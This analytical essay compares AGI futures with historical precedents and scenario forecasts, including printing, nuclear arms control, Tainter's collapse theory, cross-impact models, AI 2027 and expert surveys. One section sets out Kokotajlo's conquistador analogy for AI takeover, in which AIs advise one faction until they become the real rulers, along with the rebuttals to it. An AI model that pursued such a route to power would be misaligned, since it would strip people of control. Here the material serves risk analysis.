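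But city growth is an imperfect measure of progress. More people died in these cities than were born there, so they grew by attracting migrants, and some of the gain may have been another place's loss. Books were also expensive to move. Sending 21 of them from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. AI can reach another country almost instantly, so its benefits are less likely to stay near the people who make it.

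The harm can also be measured. Jared Rubin found in 2014 that cities with a printing press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. The Reformation gave many people a faith they preferred, but it also led to more than a century of religious wars. Heinrich Kramer's manual on finding and punishing witches, the *Malleus Maleficarum*, was first printed in the 1480s and went through more than two dozen editions. European courts executed roughly 40,000 to 60,000 people for witchcraft. Kerice Doten-Snitker and colleagues (2024) linked the spread of trials in central Europe to such manuals and to trials in neighbouring towns.

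Venice was Europe's leading printing centre in the late fifteenth century, yet Italian courts executed relatively few people for witchcraft. Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ (2018) argue that trials were most common where Catholics and Protestants competed for followers. Printing may have contributed to that rivalry, but courts and churches also affected what people did with the books. Dittmar and Seabold found that competition between printers helped determine how much they published on business education and religious argument.

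Printing is a poor guide to AI's specific effects, because nobody in 1500 could have used the falling price of books to predict Martin Luther's protest, which began in 1517, or the witch-hunts that peaked after 1560. It is better evidence that one technology can bring both abundance and crisis, since printing presses helped cities prosper and also helped people persecute their neighbours. AI could have larger effects of both kinds because it writes new material and answers questions, whereas a press only copies what someone has written.

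### Nuclear weapons

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That same month, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international inspectorate for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A critic quoted in Making Science Public (2024) replied that such rules would protect technology companies from competition without stopping anyone from building powerful AI.

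The comparison is strongest on racing. Each side in the Cold War feared falling behind, and acted on that fear even when it was wrong. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, but satellite photographs later showed that it had only a handful. Meanwhile, the American stockpile had grown from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960. Governments and companies that cannot see each other's best AI models could make the same mistake.

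Several near misses followed. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo until another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, objected. In 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that isn't enough to show that the world handles such dangers well. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would still have been 45%. At 2% a year, it would have been 20%.

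Control of nuclear weapons has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do now. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Control worked partly because bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which require large plants that inspectors can visit. Control failed where weapons were easier to hide. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them.

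AI resembles both cases. Training a leading model takes a huge number of advanced chips, which few companies can make, and satellites can see large data centres. But a finished model is a set of files that a thief can copy. Inspectors would therefore find it easier to monitor training than use. Restraint would also mean giving up more than it did with bombs, because AI earns money and may cure diseases.

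The 2026 talks between the United States and China resemble the beginning of nuclear diplomacy. Axios reported that after a summit in September, Washington announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account called for AI to remain "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

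The closest precedent for the incident channel is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. It helped the two governments communicate but did not limit weapons. They agreed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, by which time each could count the other's launchers from space. The United States and China have created their channel without first coming close to disaster, which is encouraging, but they have announced no limits on AI and no way to verify compliance with any.

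A forecast of abundance can fail even when the science behind it is sound, as happened with nuclear energy. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power now supplies only about 9% of the world's electricity, because reactors proved expensive to build and many people feared them.

### Conquest by a small group

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, argues that an AI might be able to take over the world with a much smaller initial advantage than some people think it would need, which is more power than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually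 with about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons.

Kokotajlo credits them with somewhat better technology and more experience of this kind of strategy and diplomacy. He suggests that AIs might gain power in a similar way, by advising one group of people in a conflict with another until the AIs became the real rulers.

The local allies matter more than the phrase "small group" suggests. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many from cities that resented Aztec rule. The Spanish, who made up about 1% of the attackers at most, led one side of a war between Mexico's peoples and ended up in power.

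Disease is the main point of dispute. Matthew Barnett argued in a comment on the essay that smallpox, not cunning, destroyed these empires. Before Pizarro arrived, it killed the Inca emperor and his heir, setting off a civil war. Barnett added that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, because Africans had immunity to Old World diseases. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage and won allies before smallpox struck, and that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success.

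They also disagreed about what a plague does to an empire. Suppose an empire is 10,000 times as strong as its invaders and loses 90% of its people. If its strength falls in proportion, it is still 1,000 times as strong, and the conquest remains astonishing. If the chain of command collapses and the empire loses 99.9% of its strength, it is only ten times as strong. After this exchange, Kokotajlo limited his claim to times of chaos, but withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed.

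Several failed expeditions count against his further claim that the conquerors had few failures relative to their successes. Pánfilo de Narváez, whose troops Cortés had defeated in 1520, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden in 1513, and Chinese fleets defeated the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522. Small expeditions did best where they found willing allies or could seize a ruler whom everyone obeyed.

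None of this is evidence that an AI would want power, since Cortés and Pizarro plainly came for wealth and conquest. They could also live on local food, whereas AI needs people to run its power stations and chip factories until robots can do so. Unlike them, though, an AI could copy itself. The useful inference is that division could help an AI gain power, because a company or government desperate to beat a rival may hand its AI more power than the AI could have taken by itself. This supports Bales's view that a society in crisis would be easier to take over.

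### The collapse of complex societies

Turchin explains political breakdown through hardship and elite rivalry, while the anthropologist Joseph Tainter looks at the cost of solving problems. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), he argues that a society responds to problems by adding officials, specialists, laws and armies. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones cost more and achieve less. Eventually people have little reason to keep paying for them, and the society collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

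Tainter's best-known example is Rome. Captured treasure covered the cost of early conquests, but later emperors had to use yearly taxes to pay for defending long borders. When taxes fell short, they put less silver in the coins, which were almost pure silver under Augustus but less than 5% silver by about AD 270.

AGI could reverse the falling returns by doing administrative and scientific work at a fraction of the present cost. It could also encourage societies to become far more complex. If a society with complexity C gets a benefit of 10√C, and each unit of complexity costs k, its surplus is largest when C = (5/k)².

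| Situation | Cost per unit | Complexity | Benefit | Total cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| AI halves the cost | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| AI stops working | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In this invented example, AI doubles the surplus, but society becomes four times as complex. If the AI then fails, no surplus is left, although the society had a comfortable one before it adopted AI. The society could recover by simplifying, but that takes time. Optimists and pessimists could therefore both use Tainter's theory. The result depends on how reliable the AI is and whether people keep a simpler way of doing things in reserve.

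Societies did not always collapse when their returns on complexity fell. In the seventh century the Byzantine Empire lost its richest provinces to Arab armies. It cut its administration, settled many soldiers on land instead of paying them fully in cash, and survived for another 800 years. Tainter's theory can explain Rome's collapse and Byzantium's survival in hindsight, but he offers no measure that an observer could have used to predict which would fall.

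Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, blames domination. *Goliath's Curse* (2025) covers more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. He calls hierarchies that rule by force "Goliaths", and argues that they grow where rulers can seize a surplus such as grain, control the best weapons and stop people from leaving, and that inequality then weakens them from within. Kemp lists AI, nuclear weapons and climate change among the dangers that a few rich and secretive organisations create. His three conditions closely fit the worst case for AGI, since owners could keep what the machines produced, arm themselves without soldiers and watch everyone else.

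Kemp also points out that collapse was not always bad for ordinary people. Skeletons suggest that people in much of western Europe grew taller after the Western Roman Empire fell, probably because they ate better and paid less tax. But the archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins, in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), describes worse pottery, fewer tiled roofs and smaller cattle. Adult skeletons also come mostly from people who lived long enough to benefit. Wages in England eventually about doubled after the Black Death, but that did not make the plague desirable, because it killed between a third and a half of the population.

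This consolation doesn't apply today. A Roman peasant could grow food without an emperor, but about half of the world's people now depend on crops that need synthetic fertiliser, and few city dwellers could feed themselves. Kemp agrees that a modern collapse would probably be global and far more deadly than earlier ones. The precedent supports his concern about concentrated power better than it supports any forecast of whether or when a collapse will come.

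### If no precedent fits AGI

AGI would be the first technology that could do nearly any intellectual work, including inventing more technology, so someone could reasonably conclude that precedents such as electricity and Cortés are irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this reasoning. In a passage the Berkman Klein Center quotes, they complain that utopians and pessimists both treat AI as something like "a separate species".

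If no precedent applied, both sides would lose some of their best arguments. Believers in abundance could no longer say that machines have always created new work and made people richer in the end, and those who fear crisis could no longer cite the arms race, the conquests or the fall of Rome. Neither side could call its own outcome the normal one, so both would have to argue from how AGI works, such as whether it can do new tasks as soon as they appear, and from what AI is already doing. The lack of precedent would also be a reason for less confidence in any forecast, including a forecast of disaster.

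AGI would share some features with earlier technologies. Companies would still sell it, governments would still compete over it, and it would still need chips and electricity. But precedents that depend on the limits of earlier machines, such as the growth of new jobs after the power loom, would become less relevant as AI improved.

Other lessons depend on how people behave, such as their fear of falling behind a rival or their willingness to accept a dangerous ally, and would remain relevant as long as people made the important decisions. Many of these lessons are alarming, but the one from Kennedy's mistaken forecast is encouraging. Governments kept the number of nuclear powers at nine through treaties, inspections and pressure on one another, and they could try the same methods with AGI.

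## Scenarios and forecasts compared

People easily mistake a detailed scenario for a forecast, because a story with causes and characters feels more believable than a bare claim. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events can never be more likely together than either is alone.

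Each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true in full, just as each added step makes the case for abundance less likely to hold. A scenario may still be useful for planning. A government could use one to check whether its unemployment offices would cope with a sudden wave of job losses, even if nothing else in the scenario happened.

### A method for finding stable futures

The Cascade Institute tries to replace storytelling with calculation. Its Polycrisis Core Model uses cross-impact balance analysis, a method that the researcher Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006. Researchers choose a set of systems, such as energy and world order, and list each one's possible states. They then score how strongly each state of one system promotes or inhibits each state of the others. According to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, software tests every combination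 of states to find those whose states support one another.

Scores run from −3 to +3 and express the researchers' confidence in an effect. The scores for one state's effect on another system must add up to zero, so a researcher who thinks the state makes one outcome more likely must also decide which outcomes it makes less likely.

This invented example has only two systems, politics and AI. Each row gives the effect of one state on the states in the columns.

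| | Cooperative politics | Hostile politics | Managed AI | Unmanaged AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative politics | | | +2 | −2 |
| Hostile politics | | | −2 | +2 |
| Managed AI | +1 | −1 | | |
| Unmanaged AI | −1 | +1 | | |

Suppose politics is cooperative and AI is managed. Managed AI supports cooperative politics (+1) over hostile politics (−1), and cooperative politics supports managed AI. Politics and AI are both in their best-supported states, so the combination is consistent and should last. The combination of hostile politics and unmanaged AI is also consistent.

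Cooperative politics with unmanaged AI is unstable. In that combination, hostile politics scores 2 points higher than cooperative politics (+1 against −1), and managed AI scores 4 points higher than unmanaged AI (+2 against −2). One version of the method changes only the system with the larger gap, so AI becomes managed and the world settles in the cooperative future. Under the same rule, hostile politics with managed AI ends in the hostile future.

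If the researchers worried more about unmanaged AI and changed its effect on politics from −1 and +1 to −3 and +3, the gap for politics would grow to 6 in the combination of cooperative politics and unmanaged AI. Politics would then change first, and the world would end up hostile. This one changed judgement would make both unstable combinations lead to the hostile future. The outcome also depends on the rule that only one system changes at a time. If both changed at once, the two unstable combinations would turn into each other forever.

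### What the Cascade Institute found

*Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, August 2025) describes a model of 11 systems with three to five states each, which gives 4,050,000 possible combinations. It reports that only 11 of these combinations were consistent futures for 2040. Nine were so similar that the team treated them as one outcome, "Illiberal Decline".

| Outcome | What the world is like | Combinations that end there |
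|---|---|---|
| Illiberal Decline | Poverty, inequality, authoritarian rule, violence and environmental damage | 3.04 million (75%) |
| Mad Max | Social, economic and environmental collapse | 540,000 (13%) |
| Hope | Strong democracy, guided growth, low inequality and a breakthrough in green technology | 11,000 (0.3%) |

That leaves about 460,000 combinations. The team's calculation changed every unsupported system at once, so these probably keep repeating in a cycle, as in the example.

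The percentages are not probabilities, although *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5* (Homer-Dixon, 2025) reasons that stable outcomes are probable because they can persist. Counting combinations gives all four million equal weight as starting points, but the real world has only one starting point. *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (Homer-Dixon, 2026), a presentation from August, places today's world among the 1.8 million combinations that drift towards an outcome now called "Deterioration" unless people intervene. This result is more informative than the count, though it depends on how the team describes today's world.

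The number of combinations that end in Hope also rose, from 11,000 in August 2025 to 52,000 in April 2026 and 67,000 in August 2026, but this doesn't mean the world's prospects improved by that much. By April the team had adopted a different rule, which changes one system at a time and forbids impossible jumps (Homer-Dixon, 2026, *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0*). In *Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* (2025), an account of one of his webinars, Homer-Dixon calls the model "somewhat crude" and says that the choice of rule affects the outcome.

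The model depends on 1,832 scores from a small team. Homer-Dixon and colleagues base the scores on published research and expect mistakes to cancel out as long as they are unbiased. But people who work together may make the same mistakes. If they all overestimated how strongly inequality promotes authoritarian rule, the errors would add up. The team accepts that its members' values affect their judgement, and plans to publish the scores so that critics can substitute their own.

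The team also taught Anthropic's AI model Claude the method and had it produce a separate set of scores. Homer-Dixon reports that 40% were identical to the team's and 86% were within one point. Claude's scores gave six stable futures instead of ten. Five were bad, and one was nearly identical to Hope. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because Claude learned the method from the team and probably learned about the world from much of the same research. The different number of futures also suggests that small disagreements about scores can change the result.

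AI hardly appears in the model. The August 2025 version includes a system called information technology, whose rollout can be limited, managed or unmanaged, but it has no state in which machines do most human work. Its economy can grow, stagnate or shrink, but there is no state for explosive growth. Technology is managed in Hope, but also in two of the nine versions of Illiberal Decline, so managing technology well is not enough by itself. The August 2026 version includes a stable future called "High-tech Autocracy", which is closer to the fears about AGI. The model supports the idea that bad politics, conflict and inequality can sustain one another, but it can't show whether AGI would break or strengthen that pattern.

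### Albert's seven futures

Michael Albert, who teaches environmental politics at the University of Edinburgh, also studies how crises interact, but he works through them in prose. In *Navigating the Polycrisis* (2024), he says he is less concerned with predicting the future than with helping people change it. He looks for moments when a system can't continue as before and could go in several directions.

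In one of Albert's paths, solar power becomes the cheapest source of energy, central banks support the climate transition and governments agree on carbon prices. But demand for minerals and new equipment then raises prices for years, which he calls "greenflation". Right-wing parties could use public anger to bring back fossil fuels, or the left could use it to replace capitalism with a more equal economy. Albert considers the return to fossil fuels more likely, according to The Ecologist's *From polycrisis to ecosocialism*.

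Paths like this lead to seven possible worlds by the end of the century: breakdown, neofeudalism, a volatile or a stable "technoleviathan", ecomodernist socialism, fortress degrowth and abolitionist ecosocialism. Some of these worlds combine progress with cruelty. *A Review of 'Navigating the Polycrisis'* (Shread-Hewitt, 2024) describes fortress degrowth as a world in which rich countries adopt many ecosocialist reforms at the expense of poorer ones and defend the arrangement with force.

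Albert (2025), in *Capitalism, complexity, and polycrisis*, describes AI as one of several new technologies that could solve problems, worsen them or move them elsewhere. He adds that its effects depend on the profit-seeking companies that control it. He is close to Palley here, but he doesn't think capitalism explains everything. He attributes war partly to the lack of any authority above states.

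Albert's account explains how one situation leads to the next, which a table of scores can't do. But a reader who disagrees with one link can't change it and see what happens to the rest. Copestake's (2024) review, *“Navigating the polycrisis” by Michael J. Albert*, calls any such synthesis by a single author "personal and partial" and suggests listing the causal claims systematically and comparing them with other writers' claims.

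### Five scenarios with ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, puts AI at the centre. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, arrange five scenarios by how fast AI improves and how far a single company or country dominates it. Each scenario splits into two endings. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes the first three like this:

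| Scenario | What happens | Better ending | Worse ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI runs into technical limits | AI becomes an ordinary, useful tool | Criminals use freely available AI for a wave of cyberattacks |
| Big AI | A few American companies dominate | AI agents raise growth modestly, and European rivals give customers a choice | The companies threaten to leave Europe if it regulates them |
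| Diplomacy | A frightening incident brings governments together | Global licences make AI safe, though a few firms corner the market | Trust fails and the pause becomes unstable |

The other two describe an international race and a rapid takeoff in which AI improves itself.

In the Plateau scenario, progress has stalled by late 2026 because developers have run out of good data and investors have lost interest. In reality, METR's time horizons are still growing quickly and companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. The scenario's assumption that businesses would need years to fit AI into complicated work has held up better.

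The worse ending of Big AI resembles what Turchin and Carvalho fear. By 2028 American growth has risen by one percentage point, but unemployment is up, shareholders have taken most of the gains, and people in the places that lost jobs are protesting. The better ending starts from the same world in early 2027. Paired endings like these help policymakers see which decisions might matter, but they don't measure how much, because the writers chose both endings.

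The Centre's scenarios also cover only a few of the world's other crises, while the Polycrisis Core Model includes those crises but leaves out AGI. Albert comes closest to combining AGI with the other crises, but gives no numbers.

### "AI 2027" and its revisions

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded it and started again. In the published version, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superhuman. The story then splits into two endings. If the leading company keeps racing, its AI eventually kills everyone. If the company slows down to make its AI safer, people survive and grow rich, though a small committee holds enormous power.

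The year in the scenario's title is often mistaken for its writers' median forecast for AGI, the date by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving. When the scenario appeared in April 2025, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. The median can be later than the most likely year because AGI could arrive many years after that year but only a few years before it.

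Their forecasts then moved in both directions. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and become superintelligent around 2034. In April, Kokotajlo moved his own median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had always expected slower progress, notes in its *AI 2027 Update* that the scenario's writers drifted towards its view during 2025 and "snapped back" in early 2026.

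Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They revised this estimate to about 75% in July. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added new ways to estimate when AI will take over coding. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, so it doesn't require an assumption about how long a METR time horizon AI would need to take over coding. Their forecast dates became slightly earlier.

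The largest recent change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this estimate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was already helping AI research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss every human researcher than have the world's best researchers without AI.

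The writers deserve credit for publishing their mistakes, and few other scenarios contain enough numbers for anyone to grade. But a forecast that moves by years within months is a weak basis for precise plans. The November change depends heavily on one estimate with a wide range, and the team warned that it had published quickly and might have made errors. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, that would confirm only the first half of the story. The second half, in which the AI turns on people or a committee gains great power, depends on separate assumptions.

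### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the main alternative, *AI as Normal Technology*, in the same month as *AI 2027*. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, the decision to use them and the slow reorganisation of work. A breakthrough can speed up invention while the later steps take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

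They also doubt that intelligence by itself gives a machine power. They expect people's work to shift toward supervising AI, and companies to want control over it because uncontrolled systems are bad for business. They want governments to make society resilient to accidents and attacks instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, later explained that "normal" does not mean unimportant or predictable, since electricity was normal in their sense and changed almost everything. In November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several of the *AI 2027* writers. Both groups agreed that today's AI is a normal technology, and that a strong form of AGI would not be one if companies built and deployed it soon. They still disagreed about whether that will happen.

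The steady, limited use of AI at work in 2026 fits the normal-technology view better than the apparent speed-up inside Anthropic does. Most of the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe, such as safety rules, cautious customers and old equipment, hardly affect an AI company that uses its own product to write software. Both groups could therefore be partly right in 2027, with AI research moving very fast while hospitals, schools and building firms change slowly.

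### Managing the transition

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, argues that the outcome depends on how well people manage the technology. He discusses the risks of AI acting against people's wishes, terrorists using it to make weapons, governments or companies using it to seize power, mass job losses, and unforeseen side effects. He thinks economic growth of 10% to 20% a year may be possible, and that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

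He proposes a remedy for each danger. Companies should train AI to have good values and study its inner workings to check that they have succeeded. Laws should require them to publish what they find. Governments should tax the winners to support people who lose their jobs. He rejects stopping AI or slowing it substantially as unrealistic, because other companies and countries would continue. But he again proposes denying chips to authoritarian rivals, which he argues would give democracies time to be careful.

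In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

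The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, modelled the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*. Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. The effect would be so small because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its rivals don't have to wait.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The organisers also pointed out that in February the company had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous.

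Amodei's defence is that dangerous AI would arrive anyway, so careful companies should be among the leaders. This is plausible, but every company in the race can make the same argument, and each new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. Bales argues that the same pressure might lead companies to hand more and more decisions to AI. The delay shows that a leading company can slow down somewhat without a government order. But if the estimate of two to three days is right, companies would probably have to slow down together to gain much time.

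### What experts expect

Surveys collect many opinions instead of one team's story. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran one of the largest, with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. Between 38% and 51% of respondents to the 2023 survey, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more.

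The answer depended heavily on the wording. When the same survey asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, rather than every task, the 50% date was 2116, which is 69 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The gap suggests that many AI researchers have no settled view of when full automation will arrive. The survey is also three years old.

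Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly asked the same experts new questions through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the early rounds, the experts put the chance of a "rapid" path by 2030 at about 23%. On that path, AI outperforms any human programmer and compresses years of research into weeks. They also expected people to use generative AI in 18% of American working hours by then, which would be at least five times the share Narayanan reported but far from the end of human work. Because the questions concern events whose outcomes will soon be known, the results can show which experts forecast well.

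Elon University in North Carolina gathered experts' opinions between December 2025 and February 2026. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* calls the exercise "non-scientific" because the university did not choose the experts at random. Their essays may contain good arguments, but we can't infer from their votes what experts in general believe.

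### Predictions for 2030

Few of these writers give figures for 2030, so most entries in the table are inferences from their arguments. For comparison, world output now grows by about 3% a year, and carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025. The abundance row assumes that powerful AI arrives by about 2027.

| Position | Growth | Labour share | Unrest | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Well above 3% a year, and perhaps above 10% in leading economies | Falls, but most people's incomes rise | Rises during the first job losses, then eases as living costs fall | Rise at first with construction, then fall quickly as clean energy gets cheaper |
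| Amplified crisis | Uneven, with gains in some countries and losses from crashes and cyberattacks | Falls quickly, and many people's incomes fall too | Rises in many countries, and weakened governments handle it badly | Stay high because governments are busy with other emergencies |
| Slow diffusion | Close to 3% a year, with AI adding about half a point or less | Changes little | Follows existing political and economic trends | Follow current energy policies, with a small addition from data centres |
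| Managed transition | Fast if AI is capable and safe, slower if companies and governments agree to wait | Falls before tax, but public funds and benefits replace some of the lost wages | Low where governments share the gains, high where they don't | Fall if governments require clean power for data centres, rise if they allow more gas |
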